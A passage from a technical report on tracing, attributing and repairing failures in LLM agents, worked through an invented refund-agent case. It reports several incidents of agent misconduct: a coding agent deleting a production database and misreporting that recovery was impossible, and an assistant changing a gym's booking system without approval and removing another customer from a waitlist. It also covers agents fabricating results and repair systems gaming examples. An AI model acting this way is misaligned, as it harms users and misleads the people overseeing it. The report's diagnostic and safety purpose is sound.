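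Next, FALAT labels the link between each pair of suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, introduce a new error or have nothing to do with it, and some steps lead to no later step. FALAT uses these labels to drop steps whose effects never reached the final output. It keeps up to three candidates and checks whether correcting each one would have produced the expected result.

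For the refund, the step FALAT blames would depend on the label between steps 3 and 4. If FALAT treated the payment as building on a faulty search, it would trace the failure back to step 3. If it treated the choice of version 3 as a new error, step 4 would remain a candidate. A language model chooses the label, so FALAT leaves the question the reviewers disagreed about to that model.

FALAT's best results were 46.0% on the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% on the hand-crafted ones, using a different language model for each. An earlier graph-based method, CHIEF, scored 37.3% and 17.0% with the same models.

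*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph, with two kinds of link between steps. Some links follow from how agents communicate, such as the link between a tool call and its result. Others depend on content, such as the link between a calculation and the earlier page that supplied one of its numbers. DeFA looks for suspicious steps in the graph, traces where each one got its information and how later steps used it, and then has a model choose the decisive step.

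One of the benchmark's runs shows why the links matter. The agents had to count the films that appeared in the top ten of two rankings. They answered five, but the correct count was six.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings |
| 16 | The assistant agent used the table to compare the two top tens |
| 19 | The agents gave the answer, five |

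An engineer working back from the wrong answer at step 19 would find that it agreed with the comparison at step 16. The table from step 12 was correct and listed *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. But at step 16 the assistant left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. DeFA compared the table with the assistant's reading of it and identified step 16 as the error, as the experts had.

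The refund run also has a retrieval followed by a decision, but the refund agent's search results had no dates, whereas the film table contained everything the assistant needed. The retrieval step therefore caused the failure in the refund run but not in the film run. A method for finding the faulty step has to check both what each step passed on and whether the next step used it correctly.

DeFA identified the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 runs with GLM-5.2, and in 48.9% and 50.0% with two other models. Seven other methods scored at most 43.5% on the same models. Accuracy fell when the final model was given the same candidate steps without the links showing how errors had spread, so the links themselves seem to help.

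DeFA's advantage largely disappears if near misses count. With GLM-5.2, it came within three steps of the labelled step in 71.7% of runs, compared with 68.5% for asking the model to read the whole trace at once. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simpler method was slightly ahead. This measure is very lenient for short runs, because three steps either side covers most of a ten-step run. Even so, an engineer who only needs to know roughly where to look may gain little from DeFA.

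### Rules and examples

Another approach is to state what a correct run must do and look for violations. As Deng and colleagues describe it, AgentRx checks a run against such constraints and passes the confirmed violations to a judge model, which picks the decisive step. In their tests, it scored between 35.9% and 39.7% on the whole benchmark, depending on the model.

For the refund agent, a useful constraint would be "a refund must be based on the policy in force on the day of payment." Step 4 violates this constraint, but the search in step 3 does not, so the judge would find no violation there unless another constraint required searches to exclude superseded documents. Constraints also help engineers, who can read and check a violation more easily than a bare step number.

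A program can also learn what normal steps look like. OAT, which is trained only on successful runs, learns how a model's activations usually develop and flags steps that depart from the pattern. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs instead, without labels for the decisive steps. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, so SOAP can find the common patterns in the activations and give a high score to steps that fit them poorly.

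The most unusual step often comes after the mistake. In one of their examples, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover from it. Failed retries and error messages stand out more than a wrong click. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

new score = own score + γ × average score of later steps that depend on it

The average gives more weight to later steps that depend more strongly on the earlier one. SOAP estimates this dependence from attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the average is added to the earlier step's suspicion score. Suppose the wrong click scores 0.5 and a failed retry at the end of the run scores 0.8. If γ is 0.5, the click's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while the retry stays at 0.8 because no steps follow it.

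SOAP scored 47.6% on the algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% on the hand-crafted ones when tested on half of each set. OAT scored 16.7% and 10.1% with the same model. SOAP still needs some labels, because the researchers chose settings such as γ using a separate fifth of the runs, where they knew the decisive steps. A team using it would have to label some of its own failures first or hope that the published settings work on its runs.

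### Reading the judge's activations

SOAP doesn't need access to the agent's model, because a separate open-weight model can read the trace and supply the activations. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that these raw activations don't separate decisive steps from others very well. They selected the most informative layers and trained a small network to score the steps, using about 1,000 successful and 1,500 failed runs. ReCast scored 45.4% on the algorithm-generated runs and 33.3% on the hand-crafted ones.

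Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked whether models fail at this task because they can't find the step or because they don't report it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to recognise decisive steps. For the small model Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting methods found 14.3% of the decisive steps in algorithm-generated runs and 7.1% in hand-crafted ones. The probe found 47.6% and 28.6%, a difference the researchers call a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

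The probe results don't fully support that name. The probe learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up signs of a decisive step that the model doesn't use. A second experiment partly supports the researchers' interpretation. They identified parts of the model that tended to attend to the decisive step and connected them to parts that influence the answer. Qwen 7B then named the right step in 30.2% of algorithm-generated runs and 10.7% of hand-crafted ones. The model could evidently use some of the information, though the researchers needed labels to choose which parts to connect.

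Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid labels by comparing two versions of a model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. They score each token *a*, given the preceding text *s*, as

log π(*a* | *s*) − log π₀(*a* | *s*)

where π is the probability under the trained model and π₀ the probability under the earlier one. Under idealised assumptions, this difference is proportional to how much better the token is than what the trained model would do on average. Combining the scores for a step's tokens gives a score for the step, and a low one suggests that the step was a poor choice. The researchers report that this comes close to the exact-step accuracy of a method trained for the task. It requires the weights of both versions, which many developers don't publish.

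### Comparing the scores

The following table gives exact-step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When, in percent.

| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, step by step, no answer | 15.3 | 8.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| FALAT | 46.0 | 29.1 | Rafi and colleagues |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | Jin and colleagues |
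| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0 | 39.3 | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4 | 35.7 | Zheng and colleagues |

The highest figures in both columns come from asking a recent model without any special method, but the samples are small. The percentages for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 correspond to 33 of 63 algorithm-generated runs and 11 of 28 hand-crafted ones, with 95% intervals of about 40% to 64% and 24% to 58%. The results in the last five rows all fall within those intervals, so their order means very little.

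DeFA isn't in the table because its researchers scored the two parts together. Its 52.7% is the highest of these results on the whole benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra's results combine to 43 of 91 runs, or 47%.

Better models explain much of the progress since GPT-4o, but a good method also helps. With the same model, DeFA scored 21 percentage points higher than binary search, the best of the three original methods. Running DeFA on the models that did best with direct prompting might beat both results, but nobody in these studies tried it.

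Scores on other benchmarks can be far higher. In Who&When Pro, researchers create failures by inserting errors into runs. ReCast reached 91.4% on this benchmark after training on other runs from it, and DeFA scored up to 80.3% on a sample of it. The position of an inserted error is known, so there is less room for disagreement about the label, and the error may also be easier to spot. The refund run is more like the original benchmark, because its faults arose on their own and a reviewer could argue for more than one step.

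### A shortlist for a person

If a method is wrong in nearly half of all runs, an engineer can't rely on the step it names, but the method can still reduce how much the engineer has to read. In a 60-step run, the engineer can start with the named step and the three on either side, and read the rest only if the error isn't in those seven.

Methods that score every step can also rank them. Jin and colleagues found that, on one set of runs from another benchmark, TraceElephant, ReCast's first choice was the decisive step 35.7% of the time, and its top five included that step 78.0% of the time. A random guess was right 12.6% of the time, which is about what one would expect if the runs had eight steps. Five random picks from eight steps would include the decisive step 62.5% of the time, so ReCast's shortlist is less useful than it sounds. A shortlist saves the most work on long runs, where the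 methods are also least accurate.

The engineer can check whether a step on the list meets the definition of a decisive step by correcting it, letting the agent continue and seeing whether the run succeeds, repeating this enough times to rule out luck. In the invented tests described earlier, removing version 3, as a filtered search would have done, stopped nearly all the payments, which is good evidence that correcting step 3 would make the run succeed. Going back to an earlier step is harder when the agent has changed something outside its own software. For example, AGDebugger can return a browsing agent to the page it was on, but can't take back an email the agent has sent.

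If every test on the list fails, the fault may not be in any of the steps. Attribution methods choose among the agents' actions, and most of them always name one. Both bugs in *AgentStepper*'s study were in the software around the model. If the refund agent's search tool had dropped the policy dates, an attribution method would still have named step 3 or step 4. The engineer should therefore rule out such faults before blaming the model.

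Attribution may be more reliable over many runs than over one. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each agent in the hand-crafted system made the decisive error. All three of their basic methods correctly identified the agent that made it most often, although they rarely found the exact step in a single run. With 50 wrongly paid refunds, the shop could similarly find the step that a method picks most often.

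Counting cancels out random mistakes but not a consistent bias. If a method tends to pick the step where an error becomes visible, it could pick step 4 in all 50 runs even though the search at step 3 was decisive every time. The engineer should work through a few of those runs by hand before trusting the total.

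## Using the record to repair the agent

Once the engineer knows where the refund run went wrong, the shop has to stop the agent from repeating the mistake. The first steps are to contain the failure and undo as much of it as possible. The engineer then identifies the kind of cause, chooses and tests a repair, and keeps the case as a test for later versions of the agent.

### Containing the failure

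The agent may be paying other customers by mistake while the engineer reads the trace. Switching it off would prevent that, but customers with valid claims would have to wait. The shop could instead lower the agent's limit for unapproved payments from $250 to zero, so that the agent could still answer questions and prepare refunds but an employee would release each payment. That employee needs to see which policy is in force, or they may approve the same mistake.

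The shop should also pause the scheduled deletion of traces. The repair will change the policy store, the instructions and the search tool, so the shop should save copies of them first. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the engineer should search those too. A note from August that customers have 60 days could lead the agent to apply the old rule again after the repair.

### Undoing the damage

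The trace lists what the agent changed outside its own software. In the refund run, the agent paid the customer $180 and sent them a message. The shop could ask for the money back, but the customer did nothing wrong and the shop may prefer to accept the loss.

Huo and colleagues advise companies to set up rollback procedures before they deploy an agent. When a task fails, they suggest first trying to recover, for example by rerunning the agent from the faulty step with a corrected context. That makes sense for an agent that drafts reports, but in the refund run, the customer would still have the money even if rerunning step 4 produced a refusal.

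An agent may be wrong about what it can undo. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze. The agent told him that a rollback would not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. An engineer in that position should check the platform's list of backups before accepting the agent's answer, and should also verify any claim by the agent that it has restored everything.

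GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case that ABC News reported in August 2026. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The gym's staff might still have been able to undo it if the booking system kept a history of the list. The removed customer had no access to the assistant's trace. An investigator would therefore need the gym's records as well as the assistant's.

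### Matching the repair to the cause

Different causes can produce the same wrong payment, and a repair for one may not fix another. The engineer can usually narrow down the cause by tracing the relevant fact from its source to the tool call.

| Cause | What the trace shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bad or stale data | The tool accurately returned what the source held, and the source was wrong or out of date | Correct the source, or mark the document as superseded |
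| Tool fault | The source held the right information, but the tool lost or changed it | Fix the tool, and make it report an error when something is missing |
| Unclear instruction | The context held the facts, but the instructions allowed more than one reading | Rewrite the instruction |
| Wrong inference | The facts and the rule were both clear, and the agent's conclusion did not follow | Move the rule into code, or change the model or its instructions |
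| Excess permission | The agent was able to do something its task did not require | Remove the permission, or require approval |

A failure can have more than one cause. In the gym case, an unclear instruction may have led the assistant to look for a way round the booking limit, but the assistant was also able to change another customer's place. Removing that ability would have protected the customer however the assistant read the instruction.

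A permission can also become invalid between the time the agent starts and the time it acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. To find this fault, the engineer needs the time of the permission check as well as its result.

Some tool faults do not appear in an ordinary trace. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that the agent's software may never send a command the model requested, or may return only part of the output. The system it describes therefore keeps a second trace, of the function calls inside that software.

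Suppose the search tool dropped the effective dates that the policy store holds. That is a tool fault, even though the tool ran without an error. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) similarly lists missing context and failed tool execution as separate kinds of failure. The distinction affects which repair will work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends retry logic for tool errors, which helps when a service is briefly unavailable, but retrying the policy search would return the same two undated documents.

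Incomplete results may be more dangerous than error messages. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested four models with tools that failed in different ways. The agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned a truncated but plausible result, but honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of runs when the operating system denied them access. A search tool that finds a policy without an effective date should therefore return an error instead of the policy text.

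Many of these repairs change the software around the model. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* examined about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents and classified 45% as concerning that software. Flaws in control flow, tools and logging were the most common, and nearly all the agents had them. The paper also introduces a system that diagnoses recurring faults from traces and allows only certain kinds of repair for each. The system improved performance on four benchmarks by 6.3% to 18.4%.

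### Four repairs for the refund agent

The shop could mark version 3 as superseded and exclude superseded documents from the search, so that the agent receives only version 4. This would also help any other agent that uses the same search. But it works only if someone marks the old version every time the policy changes, and the refund happened because nobody had made sure old versions stayed out of the results.

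Returning the dates with the search results works without anyone remembering to mark a document, as long as each policy has an effective date. The agent would see that version 3 expired on 31 August, and so would anyone reading the trace. The model would still have to choose between the two versions and could choose wrongly.

The quickest repair is to add "apply only the policy in force today" to the prompt, but without dates in its context, the agent can't reliably tell which policy that is. It might guess that the policy with the higher version number is current, which is true in this case but wouldn't be if the shop had published version 5 before it took effect.

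An agent may stop following even a clear instruction partway through a run. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, gave agents a diagnosis of their earlier failure and instructions for avoiding it, then followed 173 reruns of simulated customer-service tasks. After five tool calls, 71% of the reruns had not broken any of the instructions, but by the thirteenth call this was true of fewer than half. The measure is strict, because a rerun that broke one instruction once counted as a failure from then on. The instructions came in a message at the start of the rerun, and agents might follow a rule for longer if it were in their permanent instructions.

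The fourth repair is to check the return window in ordinary code before the payment goes out:

```
policy = policy_in_force(today)
if days_since_delivery > policy.return_window:
    block_refund("outside the return window")
```

This stops the payment whatever the model outputs, as long as the dates in the order record and the policy store are right. It does not stop the agent from telling a customer that they have 60 days. It would also block refunds that an employee wanted to allow as exceptions, so the shop needs a way to approve those.

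The shop should add the code check first, because it protects the money immediately, and then fix the search so that the agent gives customers correct information. The prompt change adds little once the search returns only the current policy. If the shop instead wrote "the return window is 30 days" into the prompt, the agent would probably pass every test based on the original failure, but it would be wrong again as soon as the shop changed the policy.

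Automated repair systems are also prone to copying the answers to their example tasks into the agent's software, which is the easiest way to raise the score when there are only a few examples to learn from. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads an agent's traces and changes the part of its software where an error arose. To prevent such copying, the researchers had a reviewing model reject repairs that stated facts about the examples. In one setting, it rejected 5 of 19 repairs.

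### Testing the repair

The engineer reruns the original case from step 3, using the repaired search tool and a saved copy of the policy store. The stored search result can't be used because it contains the fault. The code check should be off for this test. If it were on, it would block any wrong payment, and the engineer would not find out whether the agent was still trying to make one.

The earlier tests of the unrepaired agent produced 24 refunds in 30 reruns. Suppose the repaired agent produces none. If its true rate of wrong payments is *p*, and the reruns are independent, the chance of 30 without a mistake is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

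(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The agent could therefore still be paying wrongly almost 10% of the time. The Wilson interval gave a slightly higher limit of 11%, mainly because it is two-sided. Dividing 3 by the number of reruns gives a quick approximation of the limit, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 reruns. That result would apply only to this customer's request. Other customers will word their requests differently, so the engineer should test a selection of those too.

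An agent that refused every refund would also pass this test, so the engineer must test valid requests too. The (invented) results might look like this:

| Delivered | Correct outcome | Paid before the repair | Paid after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days ago | Refuse | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 30 days ago | Pay | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20 days ago | Pay | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The three refusals in the last row could be due to chance, but the engineer should read their traces. Perhaps in all three the agent asked the customer to prove the delivery date, although the order record already contained it. The new dates in the search results might have made the agent more cautious. If so, the repair has replaced some wrong payments with wrong refusals, which are harder on customers.

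Parashar and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off. On one benchmark, an auditor that re-examined every finished answer rewrote 82 of 120, correcting 5 wrong answers and spoiling 9 right ones. On another, an auditor improved 2 answers and made 6 worse. Their system discarded both auditors. Most of the checks it kept compared an intermediate result with recorded evidence before the agent relied on that result. For example, one compared each note with its source when the agent saved the note, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. The refund check is similar because it compares the agent's decision with the policy store before the payment.

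The engineer should then save the case as a regression test, which the shop runs whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool. The test needs the customer's request with personal details replaced, the order record, a copy of the policy store and the correct outcome. It should also include valid requests and an invented version 5 of the policy with a different return window, to catch a repair that hard-codes the number 30. Huo and colleagues note that developers often inspect traces when debugging but rarely turn those checks into automated tests.

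A few reruns after each change will often miss a rare error. If the agent pays wrongly in 5% of cases, ten reruns will all pass about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The shop can run the code check's tests after every change with little effort, because an order delivered 31 days ago will always produce the same answer. It can save the longer series of reruns for larger changes.

### Finding the other customers

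Someone noticed this refund, but other customers may have received money by the same mistake. The shop can search its trace store for every run since 1 September in which version 3 entered the context. Suppose it finds 1,200, of which 640 ended in a refund. Most of the refunded orders had been delivered within 30 days before the payment and qualified under either version. Another 56 had been delivered between 31 and 60 days before it. An employee had approved 6 of those as exceptions, which leaves 50 to review.

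Searching only for payments would miss customers who have not asked for a refund yet. The agent may have told some of them that they had 60 days, and they may be planning to return something on day 50. The shop can find these customers by searching the agent's messages. Before the new check starts blocking their refunds, the shop should decide whether to honour what the agent told them.

If version 4 had instead extended the window from 30 days to 60, the stale document would have led the agent to refuse valid claims, and the search would also need to cover refusals. Some of the customers affected would never have complained, so the trace store might be the only way to find them.

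### How much traces help with repair

Several studies have tested whether a diagnosis based on a trace can rescue a failed run. In *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model read the trace of a failed run, proposed where each attempt at the task had gone wrong, and rewrote the plan or an instruction at that point. The agents then reran from there three times for each change. These reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on two harder sets of web-research tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on mathematics problems. On one of the harder sets, two methods that critiqued the final answer rescued none of the 26 failed tasks.

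An intervention can also show that the diagnosis was wrong. In one run, the model's diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a file. The new instruction was to open the file, which the agent had already done. The agent opened it again and the run still failed. But between 29% and 67% of the tests on web-research tasks were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. One agent had no way to jump to the bottom of a web page and could not read PDFs properly. After the researchers fixed both problems, corrected instructions led to solutions for three tasks whose earlier tests had been inconclusive.

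The main results in *DoVer* don't include plain reruns for comparison, so some of the rescued runs might have succeeded anyway. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison on different tasks. Their system, which bases its advice on the trace and can correct the agent again during the rerun, repaired 69% of the tasks that had failed at first, while plain reruns repaired 43%. On banking tasks, the hardest group, the figures were 59% and 27%. The diagnosis helped, but much of the recovery came from having another try. A shop can't rely on retries in the same way, because it has no benchmark for checking whether a retry got a live refund decision right.

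In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find the decisive step and explain the error. They gave its explanations to three existing agent systems over three rounds of attempts, and performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%. Two older self-correction methods, both using GPT-4.1, did worse, and one lowered accuracy for one system. In an example that resembles the refund run, an agent retrieved a sales file with the wrong date at step 2, but the error became apparent only at step 11. Their model identified step 2, while another small model picked a code error at step 6.

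AgenTracer found the exact step in only 21% of the hand-crafted runs in Who&When, so its explanations may be useful even when they identify the wrong step. The experiment does not show how much the trace itself contributed, because the rival methods received it too.

Researchers have to withhold the trace to measure how much it contributes. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) did this in *Meta-Harness* with a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote the software around a text-classification model. The coding agent could see its earlier code and scores in every condition.

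| Also available | Median accuracy of the versions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median version written with traces beat the best version written without them. Summaries gave almost no benefit, so the shop has good reason to keep the full traces even if its engineers mostly read summaries.

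Two other experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. With the complete *Vestrum* system, an agent passed 16 software checks that it had previously always failed. With a version that saw only final outputs, it passed one such check, but that version also lacked several other parts of the system. *EMHO* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that navigate simulated spaces. When the system could also see its earlier changes, it scored 76.7 with traces and 70.0 without them. When it could not, it scored 66.7 with traces and 63.3 without. All four scores are consistent with a test of only 30 tasks, in which case the differences between scores with and without traces amount to one or two tasks.

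All three experiments tested AI systems that improved software over many attempts, not engineers repairing a known fault. The user studies by Yan and colleagues and in *AgentStepper* gave every participant a record and compared ways of displaying it. There seems to be no controlled comparison of people repairing agents with and without traces. In the refund case, an engineer without a trace would know the amount, the order and the message to the customer, but could only guess that the agent had seen two undated policies.

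### Looking past the faulty step

Correcting step 3 would prevent this refund, but the shop might make a similar mistake when it next changes its delivery charges. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident analysis method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to find the design weaknesses that allow such errors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend system-theoretic approaches, which include CAST, for analysing the security of agents.

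A CAST investigator first describes what happened and which hazard the system should have controlled. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controller gets. For each part, the investigator asks what it was responsible for and why its actions made sense given the information available. They also look for problems that affect several parts at once, such as poor communication or a change that nobody reviewed. Finally, they recommend improvements.

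Suppose an investigation of the refund finds the following:

| Part of the system | Responsibility | Why it did not prevent the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Apply the policy in force | Its context contained no dates |
| Search tool | Supply the relevant policy | Its developers had designed it for employees, who could open the full document |
| Payment software | Block unauthorised refunds | It checked the amount but not the return window |
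| Policy team | Keep the policies up to date | Nobody had told them that an agent was using the store |
| Finance team | Find wrong refunds | They audited only refunds above $500 |

Failure attribution would stop at one of the first two rows. The last three rows suggest different repairs. The policy team could run the agent's regression tests before publishing a new version, and the finance team could add a random sample of small refunds to its audit. Those changes would also help with a faulty delivery charge, which a check on the return window would miss.

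CAST does not measure how much each weakness contributed. The engineer can test some of them, for example by restoring the dates and rerunning the agent, but can't rerun the months in which nobody audited small refunds. The method also takes time. Much of the evidence is outside the trace, so the investigator would have to read the search tool's design documents and interview the people who set up the agent. A full investigation would be excessive for one $180 refund, but might be worthwhile for 50 of them, or for an agent that had closed customers' accounts.
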